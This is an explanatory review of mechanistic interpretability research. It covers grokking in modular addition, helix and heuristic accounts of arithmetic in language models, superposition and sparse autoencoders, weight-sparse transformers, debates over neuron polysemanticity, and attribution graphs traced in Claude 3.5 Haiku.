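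Even here, one step is partly unexplained. The products in the identities appear in the neurons' activations, but Nanda and colleagues couldn't isolate the computation that combines them, as Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) point out in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. Not every network trained on the task uses this method. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues found two algorithms in small transformers, which they called "Clock" (the method above) and "Pizza". Pizza also uses circles, but computes the cosine of half the angle as an intermediate step. An explanation of one trained network may therefore not hold for another that gives the same answers.

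### Sudden success after slow progress

The network trained on only 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon answered all the training sums correctly but did badly on the rest, as a network that had memorised its training data would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, so they could measure how much of it was present at any point in training. They removed the five frequencies from the network's scores and recorded the loss on the training sums, which would barely rise if the network had only memorised answers. They also tested how well the five frequencies worked alone.

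The two measures divide training into three phases. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually built the circular algorithm, though its accuracy on unseen sums barely changed. Finally, weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, removed the memorised answers. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), these had been adding noise that drowned out the general algorithm. So accuracy jumped only after the network had learned the algorithm. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks didn't grok.

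*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a transition from rote memorisation to principled understanding. The network found a rule that works on the 70% of sums it hadn't seen, which memorisation can't do. But its parameters fix the size of the circle at 113, so the rule doesn't work for any other modulus. The analysis took a lot of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues say that their measures are specific to this task and couldn't have predicted when the jump would happen.

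### A helix or a bag of heuristics

A language model learns arithmetic from whatever sums appear in its training text, and there is no particular reason for it to learn an equally tidy method. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for one in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have 6 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

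In all three models, nine quantities described the activation for a number fairly well. One is the number itself, which grows along a straight line. The other eight are the cosine and sine for each of four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers and each form a helix when combined with the line.

The circles work like the hands of a clock. In 27 + 35, the hand with period 100 makes 0.27 of a turn for 27, and the hand with period 10 makes 2.7 turns, so it points at 0.7. For 35, the hands point at 0.35 and 0.5. Adding these positions gives 0.62 for the slow hand and 1.2 for the fast one, which is the same position as 0.2. The slow hand puts the answer near 62, and the fast hand gives its last digit, 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use circles for accuracy, since a small error along a single line would be enough to produce a neighbouring number.

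"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tests whether models use a helix-shaped representation of numbers when they add. The researchers gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation with their nine-part helix description of the right one. This raised the logit of the correct answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the right number's full activation and 6.13 when they used a standard compression to the same number of dimensions. Because a flexible enough map can fit anything, they also fitted a helix to the numbers in random order, and it had no causal effect.

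They then traced the steps in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. They didn't find out exactly how layers 14 to 18 combine the two helices, and the same step is missing from the account of the small network.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had studied two of the same models, along with two versions of Llama 3, and described a much messier method. Across all four basic operations, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough for most of the models' performance. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68 = 158, for example, one neuron is active when the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to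 the first number being even, or to a particular remainder. Each contributes a little, and 158 gets the highest logit because it fits many of these patterns at once. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and argue that it is neither an algorithm nor memorisation.

They matched 91% of the most important neurons in Llama 3 8B to such rules. The matching was fairly loose, since a neuron's strongest responses had to overlap with a rule by only 60%. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose the list of rules themselves. Switching off the neurons for one rule gave better evidence. This reduced accuracy by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on sums where the rule applied, and by less on other sums.

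These accounts are more compatible than they sound. Suppose the input to a neuron is cos(2π(a+b−2)/10) and the neuron is active only when this exceeds 0.5. It then responds to sums that end in 1, 2 or 3. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a heuristic about the last digit, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that it reads the helix for the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the inputs of GPT-J's neurons with waves of this kind, and the fits kept about 75% of the performance of the real inputs. At least some of the heuristics found in individual neurons may therefore be parts of a calculation with circles.

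Researchers still disagree about whether the circles explain most of the calculation. Nikankin and colleagues argue that wave-like features are only part of the mechanism, and some of Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence supports this. The helix did worse than the standard compression on whole-number division, on multiplication by 1.5 and on solving x − a = 0. It also had less causal effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, although Llama was by far the best at addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock method may be one of several that a model uses together.

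Arithmetic in these models also didn't develop by grokking. Nikankin and colleagues analysed copies of Pythia-6.9B saved at different points in training and found that the heuristics built up gradually. These heuristics already explained most of the model's arithmetic in the earliest copy that was any good at it, and no other method seemed to come before them.

Both accounts apply to models that treat a number such as 226 as one token. Gemma 2 treats each digit as a separate token, so it must also carry between digits. Quirke and Barez found that small transformers trained on digit-by-digit addition handle each digit position in its own parallel stream and use different algorithms for different positions.

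### Counting characters to break a line

Curved representations also appear in larger models and outside arithmetic. In 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. If previous lines are at most 40 characters long and the current one has 36, the word "shelf" won't fit, so the model should predict a line break. This takes several steps because the model receives text as tokens rather than characters, and the text doesn't state the width.

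The study found that the model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position along a curve in its activations, and the line width as a position along a similar curve. Attention heads turn one curve relative to the other so that the two positions line up when the end of the line is near. Modular addition uses the same basic method, where a dot product is largest when two angles match. Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. The model represents these two quantities in separate directions, so a simple threshold is enough to determine whether the word fits.

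Claude learned to count characters on its own, because its training data includes text with fixed line widths and counting helps to predict that text. This makes the result more relevant to chatbots than modular addition is, but line breaking is still a narrow skill, and researchers can easily calculate the right answer.

### Heads that handle roles instead of words

A basic induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word that followed it. It can't complete "cup pen cup, dog sun dog, hat key", because "key" hasn't appeared before. Finding the right continuation, "hat", requires the rule that the third word in each group repeats the first.

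Yukang Yang and colleagues studied such puzzles in 2025, mainly in Llama 3 70B, and found three groups of attention heads that work in sequence. Heads in the early layers represent each word by its role in the pattern, so that "cup", "dog" and "hat" all count as A, and "pen", "sun" and "key" as B. Heads in the middle layers then work like induction heads, but on roles instead of words, and predict that A comes next. Later heads find the word that currently has the role of A, "hat", and raise its probability.

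This is good evidence that a transformer can apply a rule to words it has never seen in that pattern, which critics of neural networks have often doubted. The rules are very simple, though, and a model with heads that can track two roles in a three-word pattern may not be able to keep track of the many variables in a long proof.

### The belief heads that Mechanist found

Researchers formed and tested the hypotheses behind all of these accounts by hand. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that does much of this work. People give it a topic and criteria for success. The agents propose a hypothesis about a model's internals, run experiments using a library of 32 methods, check the results and revise the hypothesis if necessary.

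Language models from several companies sometimes confuse what a prompt says someone believes with what the models have learned is true. The 2026 World Cup final took place in New Jersey. If a prompt says that James believes it was in Los Angeles, a model should answer "Los Angeles" when asked what James believes and "New Jersey" when asked where the final was. To study this, Mechanist ranked the attention heads of Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, by their importance for each kind of question, then set the output of the top-ranked heads to zero.

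| Heads set to zero | Accuracy on what James believes | Accuracy on the fact, despite what James believes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Head 1 in layer 4 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Head 1 in layer 9, head 5 in layer 7, head 1 in layer 12 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

The damage was specific, since the model still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before and removing random heads had little effect. Mechanist found similar heads in a larger Pythia model and in OLMo, another open model family.

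Wang and colleagues call this a mechanism theory of belief, but the results also fit a simpler explanation. In this task, the model can report what James believes by copying the city in the prompt. The head in layer 4 might just copy, while the three other heads recall the fact and override the copied answer. Without those three, the model would answer Los Angeles to both questions, which matches the scores of 1.00 and 0.21. Removing random heads can't rule this out. Prompts that mention Los Angeles without saying anyone believes the final is there would be a better test.

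The finding is useful under either interpretation. Mechanist trained a small probe to recognise which kind of question a prompt contained, then strengthened the corresponding heads while the model answered. This improved accuracy by 15.3 points in the 410-million-parameter version of Pythia, 8.8 points in the 1-billion version and 3.5 points in the 2.8-billion version. Adding a hint to the prompt improved accuracy by at most 3.1 points. The benefit shrank as the models grew, and all of them are tiny compared with current chatbots.

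### General rules and narrow ones

Language models seem to use both general rules and narrow ones, often within the same calculation. Induction heads work on tokens that the model has never seen together, and the heads that track roles do something similar with patterns. In arithmetic, the helix is a general way of representing numbers, but the neurons that turn it into an answer each cover a limited range of cases. Othello-GPT may also combine the two, since it represents the whole board, but work mentioned by Nikankin and colleagues found many heuristics behind its predictions of legal moves.

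A network's training probably determines its mixture of general algorithms and rough rules. The modular addition network trained on only one kind of sum for 40,000 passes, under a constant penalty on large parameters that favoured a compact solution. Sums are a small part of what a language model reads, so rough rules may reduce its loss enough that training goes no further. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and architecture. That seems too strong as a general forecast, since Llama 3.1 8B already got 98% of two-number sums right, and enough narrow rules can cover a range as small as 0 to 99 almost completely.

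Accuracy on familiar problems therefore can't always distinguish a bag of heuristics from a general algorithm, but the two fail differently. The problems Llama 3 8B got wrong matched more of its rules on average than the ones it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected it to fail where too few rules applied. The rules matching the failed problems added slightly less support for the correct answer. Knowing which rules apply to a sum isn't enough to predict whether the model will solve it, because the outcome also depends on how strongly each neuron responds.

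## Sparse autoencoders, superposition and the search for the right unit

The neurons behind arithmetic, many of them tied to a simple pattern in the numbers, were much easier to describe than most neurons researchers had examined in language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and the requests that web browsers send to servers. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. When one is active, they can infer little from it about what the model is computing.

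Neurons had been the natural place to start. The individual numbers in the residual stream have no special status, because rotating every vector in it and adjusting the neighbouring parameters to undo the rotation would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why feed-forward neurons are different. The network applies a non-linear step to each neuron separately, such as setting it to zero when it is negative, and a rotation would change the result of that step. This makes neurons special directions, and it would be convenient if every feature lined up with one, but nothing in training requires that.

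### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition would explain the mess. Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to store three features: whether a text is about cats, tax or football. It can give each feature an arrow of length 1 and space the arrows 120 degrees apart:

cats = (1, 0), tax = (−0.5, 0.87), football = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's arrow and replacing a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. Elhage and colleagues write this as x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Here x lists the strengths of the features, W holds the arrows and turns x into an activation, Wᵀ takes the dot products, and b is an adjustable constant for each feature, which is zero in this example.

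| Features present | Activation | Dot products (cats, tax, football) | Final reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cats and tax | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single feature perfectly, but when two are present both come out at half strength, and when three are present it loses them all. The arrangement only helps if features rarely occur together.

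Suppose each feature is present, with strength 1, in a fraction p of texts, independently of the others. The three arrows then produce an average squared error of 1.5p² + 1.5p³. If the network instead gave two features a number each and always guessed p for the third, the average squared error would be p(1 − p). The arrows therefore have the smaller error only when each feature is present in less than a third of texts. When p is 0.05, their error is 0.004, about a twelfth of the alternative's 0.048.

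Elhage and colleagues saw the same switch when they trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, in overlapping directions. Networks without the final non-linear step never did this. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks noisily imitate much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron, though they say it is very unclear what carries over from their toy networks.

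Each of the two numbers in the cat example looks polysemantic on its own. The first, for instance, rises with cats and falls with tax and football. But polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition, as the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. If cats lie along (1, 1) and tax along (1, −1), both neurons respond to both topics, even though the two features fit into two dimensions without interference.

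Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent superposition by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. To explain why, they consider four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each followed by its own token, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but must otherwise spread its probability evenly over three tokens, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, because its loss is lower.

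### Learning a dictionary of directions

If features overlap, researchers have to find the arrows without knowing in advance what they stand for. Even with the arrows in hand, recovering three strengths from two numbers has endless solutions, unless most of the strengths are zero. A sparse autoencoder uses that assumption to learn the arrows and the strengths together. For an activation x, it computes

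f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

and training adjusts it to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first line, the encoder, subtracts a learned baseline b from the activation, multiplies the result by a table Wₑ with one row per dictionary item, adds a constant for each item and sets negative values to zero. The result is f, the list of strengths. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds the activation by adding b to the sum of the items' directions d, weighted by their strengths. The first term of the loss measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original. The second penalises the total strength, so a larger λ leaves fewer items active but makes the reconstruction worse. The directions are all kept at length 1 because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

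With the three arrows as its dictionary, the autoencoder can represent the activation (−0.5, 0.87) as one unit of tax, for a total strength of 1. Using the two original numbers instead would give a total of 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37, so the penalty is lower with the arrows.

Bricken and colleagues applied this to a one-layer transformer with 512 feed-forward neurons, using 8 billion recorded activations. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and closely examined one with 4,096. One of the researchers then scored the interpretability of features and neurons out of 14, without knowing which was which. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

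*Towards Monosemanticity* tested whether one of its features represents Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the tokens in the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The neuron that matched the feature best responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The strongest evidence is that removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The autoencoder was trained only on activations, without information about how they affect the output.

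In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from one middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, using dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million items. The best-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a later edition of the company's report, reports that for 82% of features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. When the researchers compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, the features were significantly easier to interpret.

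### Dead, split and absorbed features

Some dictionary items never become active. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset these dead items to match activations that the dictionary reconstructed badly. The share of dead items grew with dictionary size, from about 2% in the smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet to about 65% in the largest.

Features also split as the dictionary grows. With 512 items, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 items there were three, and with 16,384 many more. Of the three, one responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text, which the researchers discovered only after decoding the strings. In one larger dictionary, more than a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. If the number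 of features depends on the size of the dictionary, it is hard to say how many the model has.

Absorption does more damage to an explanation, because a feature unexpectedly stays off for some inputs it should cover. David Chanin and colleagues described it in 2024 in *A is for Absorption*. They used a task with known answers, which was to identify the first letter of a word. Suppose one direction means "starts with S", another means the word "short", and the two are at right angles. The activation for "short" contains one unit of each, so a dictionary with both items has a sparsity penalty of 2. If the second item instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the activation equally well on its own, with a penalty of 1.41. But then the "starts with S" feature stays off for "short", and anyone using it to find words that start with S will miss that one. Chanin and colleagues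 found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, and changing the size or sparsity didn't get rid of it.

### Different seeds and random networks

Bricken and colleagues checked whether their features were just a by-product of the method. They trained a second transformer from different random starting values, trained a separate dictionary on it, and looked for the closest match to each feature. The median correlation was 0.72, against 0.46 for the closest neurons. They took this as a sign that the features are not specific to one model.

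Results from larger models are less consistent. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained several autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. When each dictionary had 131,000 features, only 30% of them appeared in every dictionary. The two studies measured similarity differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a dictionary that shares under a third of its features with others trained on the same activations can't be an inventory of what the model represents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that an autoencoder can function well without learning reproducible features. One reply is that two dictionaries may divide the same region of activation space in different ways. That would make the region reproducible, but not the individual features that people name.

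Random networks are the other standard control. Bricken and colleagues shuffled their transformer's parameters and trained a dictionary on the result. It contained many features for single tokens and others they couldn't interpret, so they concluded that training had created the richer structure in the original model's features. But in later experiments on larger transformers, where language models wrote and graded the explanations, features from networks with random parameters scored about as well as features from trained ones. Text is already sparse, since any passage uses only a few of the words in the language, and a random network may preserve this structure. Some features of trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but we can't tell how many from the usual average scores.

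A feature's name can also suggest a neater concept than the one the feature responds to. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* mentions a feature for "God" that could also respond to awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion.

Sparse autoencoders also assume that features are directions, which the days of the week and the helix for numbers already put in doubt. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes a network that controls a car on a hill. Moving the network's activation in a straight line from one position of the car to another passes through states where the output is garbled, and along some of these lines the position jumps to a different one. The positions lie on a curve, which an autoencoder can only cover with many short, straight pieces.

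### Redesigned dictionaries

New designs address several of these failures. The original penalty makes strengths too small even when the dictionary is perfect. If the true strength is 1, the loss (1 − f)² + λf is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the autoencoder outputs 0.9. JumpReLU autoencoders leave a strength unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold, set it to zero otherwise, and penalise the number of active items instead of their total strength. BatchTopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the largest strengths across a batch of activations, so a complicated text can use more items than a simple one.

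Matryoshka autoencoders, named after the Russian dolls, address absorption by training nested groups of items, each of which has to reconstruct the activation on its own. A general item such as "starts with S" in a small group must still activate on "short", because the more specific item for "short" is only in a larger group.

Fixing one problem can make another worse. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders that keep only the largest strengths learned less consistent features across random seeds than those trained with the older penalty. Nobody has a good measure of success, either. Bricken and colleagues looked for one but ended up using several, including their own impression of whether the features made sense. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on a rap verse about the field, criticizes the training of these autoencoders as more art than science.

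### Features against ordinary probes

A dictionary could have all these faults and still be useful. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 classification datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). For each dataset, they trained a probe on only the few features that differed most between the two classes, and ordinary probes on the full activation. They then made the task harder by using few examples, lopsided classes, wrong labels, or test texts unlike the training texts. A probe that can only use meaningful features should be harder to mislead in these conditions.

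To keep the comparison fair, the researchers asked what someone would gain by adding feature probes to her existing tools and choosing which tool to use by its performance on held-back data. The feature probes performed best on some datasets, but adding them brought no consistent improvement. They also seemed good at exposing mislabelled data and misleading shortcuts in datasets, but the researchers found that simpler methods could do the same.

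Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in March 2025 on the more practical problem of recognising harmful requests. Their test included kinds of data absent from training, such as jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect. Probes on a small number of autoencoder features did well on familiar data but clearly worse on new data. Retraining the autoencoder on chat conversations closed about half of the gap. The team then cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. The method was similarly disappointing in comparisons of ways to steer a model.

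Defenders reply that these are the wrong tests. Anyone who already has labelled examples of a concept can train a probe for it, so autoencoders should be most useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to label. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, by Kenny Peng and colleagues (2025), makes this case. The base64 feature supports it, since no one would have trained a probe for base64 strings that contain ordinary text. The argument is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the hope, which many people had, of a complete list of a model's concepts that could be searched for dangerous ones. Absorption and disagreement between seeds rule out such a list, though autoencoders can still be useful for generating hypotheses.

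Researchers still use sparse autoencoders. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for browsing the insides of models, hosts dictionaries for recent open models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. Newer methods also build on the idea, including transcoders, which imitate what a feed-forward layer does instead of just reconstructing its activations.

### Networks with most connections removed

In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (late 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and forced nearly all the parameters to be zero, about 999 in every 1,000 in the sparsest networks. Bricken and colleagues had limited how many neurons could be active, whereas Gao and colleagues limited the connections, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few places. A concept spread over many neurons would need many connections, which these networks don't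 have.

For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers deleted as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance at a fixed level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks of similar ability. One circuit closes quotation marks in Python, where a string must end with the same type of mark that opened it. At the opening mark, one neuron detects a quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening mark, copies its type and raises the probability of the matching mark. This explains the whole algorithm, whereas the accounts of modular addition and GPT-J's sums left steps unexplained.

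These sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of the same ability, so they are impractical for building chatbots. The circuits also explain only the sparse network, which may solve the task differently from the models people use. Gao and colleagues tried to connect a sparse network to an existing dense one by training translators between their activations, but that work is at an early stage.

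### The case for neurons, again

Ordinary neurons may be a better unit of analysis than researchers had thought. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a behaviour involves about as few feed-forward neurons as autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are". If that holds widely, researchers can trace circuits without first training an autoencoder, and so avoid the errors it introduces.

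Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, went much further on 15 October 2026 in an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that most neurons have one central concept and that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. He had helped produce that evidence by co-writing a 2020 paper that made a neuron in InceptionV1, Google's image-recognition network, the textbook example of mixed meanings. The neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

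Looking at the images again, Cammarata noticed that they all contain a V shape. The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes suppress it, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he qualified this on 30 October, saying that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that they share the V shape.

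Cammarata's examples from language models follow the same pattern. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes one about a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to web addresses written in base64. Cammarata expected the mixture to be arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them. Another neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. He calls this recursive generalisation. As a neuron develops, it starts to detect things related to what it already detects, whereas superposition would put unrelated things together because they seldom occur at the same time.

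Beyond the examples, the evidence is an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. A neuron in such a model can be positive or negative, and the two signs can mean different things, so the audit counts each sign as a separate "pole". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that 7% have two related jobs and that 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He also returned to GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons, of which he had interpreted 1.7% at OpenAI in 2023. He now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, as Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit preliminary, and a technical paper is still to come.

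An OpenAI employee who posts as roon called it possibly "a major moment in scientific history". Interpretability researchers were calmer. thezvi warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different models. The standard also seems to have changed. The 2023 project had a language model write an explanation for each neuron, then tested how well that explanation predicted the neuron's activations, which is a harder standard to meet than having one main job. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him.

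The number of meanings counted in a neuron depends on where one meaning ends and the next begins. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system of AI agents that sorts the texts activating a neuron into clusters of meaning, found about five clusters per neuron in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B when run without its refinement step. Cammarata might well describe the same five clusters as a trunk and its branches. But people who keep looking for something a set of texts has in common will usually find it. To check for this, researchers could run a control like the one for random networks. They could mix the texts that activate two unrelated neurons, present them as one neuron's, and see how often the auditors still report a single main job. They could also write down the concept first and use it to predict the neuron's response to new texts.

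Nanda also worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does with no guarantee that they have seen the rest. A harmless neuron for pointed objects could be part of something harmful when it is active together with others. The V-shape neuron can't distinguish a cat from a car on its own, so later layers have to use several neurons at once to tell them apart. Neurons also exist only in the feed-forward layers, so even perfectly readable ones wouldn't identify what attention heads move through the residual stream.

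Cammarata's answer is to explain the whole network. He expects this to be easier than explaining one vague concept such as deception, which he thinks consists of many finer parts, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours can be doing, as in a crossword. Outsiders are beginning to get the material to test this. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) announced on 9 November that the site had added 8.6 million neurons from nine models, along with 1.3 million explanations from its users.

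## Attribution graphs that trace a single answer

Even with readable features or neurons, researchers can't explain an answer until they know which of them influenced which others in producing it. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on a way to trace those influences. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features behind one particular output and their effects on one another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported its best-known results.

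### Building a graph

The feed-forward layers are hard to trace because their neurons apply a non-linear step and often have several meanings. Ameisen and colleagues therefore replaced them with transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input and so can do the layer's job. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. For layer 3, the calculation is

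a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here x₃ is the residual stream, and the learned table E₃ turns it into a list of feature strengths, a₃. JumpReLU sets strengths below a threshold to zero. The tables D convert the active features of layers 1 to 3 into the predicted output, ŷ₃. Training reduces the gap between predicted and real outputs at every layer and penalises using many features. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and its reconstruction error was still 21.7%.

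Features that write to many layers make the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version needed only features in the first layer. But if the original model passes the information along step by step, the shorter graph misrepresents how it works.

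Replacing a model's feed-forward layers with transcoders gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested one built from an 18-layer model, using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which made the test fairly hard. The replacement's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of these prompts. Because a replacement that disagrees half the time can't explain the original, they make two corrections for each prompt they study. They add error terms equal to the difference between each layer's real output and the transcoder's prediction, and they hold the attention weights and the rescaling in layer normalisation at their values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way.

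With these values fixed, a signal passes from one feature to the next only through multiplication by constants and addition. That gives a simple formula for the influence of feature s on feature t:

influence = strength of s × weight from s to t

The weight measures how closely the output of s matches the input t responds to, summed over all direct paths between them. Suppose a "Texas" feature with strength 4 has a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", and a feature for naming capitals with strength 3 has a weight of 0.6 to the same feature. They contribute 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 and 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. If an error term contributes −0.3, the total is 3.5, and the Austin feature activates if this exceeds its threshold.

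Even a short prompt can produce millions of such connections. An algorithm removes the features and connections that matter least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features, and the graph then explains 20% less of the model's behaviour. Hundreds of features often remain. Researchers label each one by reading texts that activate it, and group features with similar roles by hand.

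The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing features in that model, usually by suppressing a whole group, and checking whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. Some of these checks are weaker evidence than they seem, because the intervention blocks knock-on effects within a chosen range of layers, so the results there agree with the graph automatically. Ameisen and colleagues also typically tried several ranges and used the one with the largest effect. Changes in the model's final output are better evidence, and Lindsey and colleagues regard them as the most important check.

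### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The attribution graph for this answer contained the two-step route. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-promoting features then raised the score of "Austin". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to reason and take a shortcut at the same time.

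Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed one group of features at a time in the original model. Without the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. Without the features for naming a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. For the most convincing test, they replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt to find the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

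A memorised link between "Dallas" and "Austin" can't explain that answer. The model must have later steps that take a state and produce its capital, and they work even when the state comes from another prompt. The swap doesn't measure how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcut, because the researchers chose the strength of the California features. They sometimes had to inject features more strongly for places other than US states.

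### One meaning in three languages

The same kind of swap can test whether a model has separate mechanisms for each language. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in equivalent English, French and Chinese prompts. In all three graphs, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, while other features tracked the language and selected its word for "large".

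The researchers could change each part separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using. Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat produced the opposite of "hot" in each language, and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. The synonym swap worked only when the new features were set to about four times their normal activation, but this threshold was similar in all three languages.

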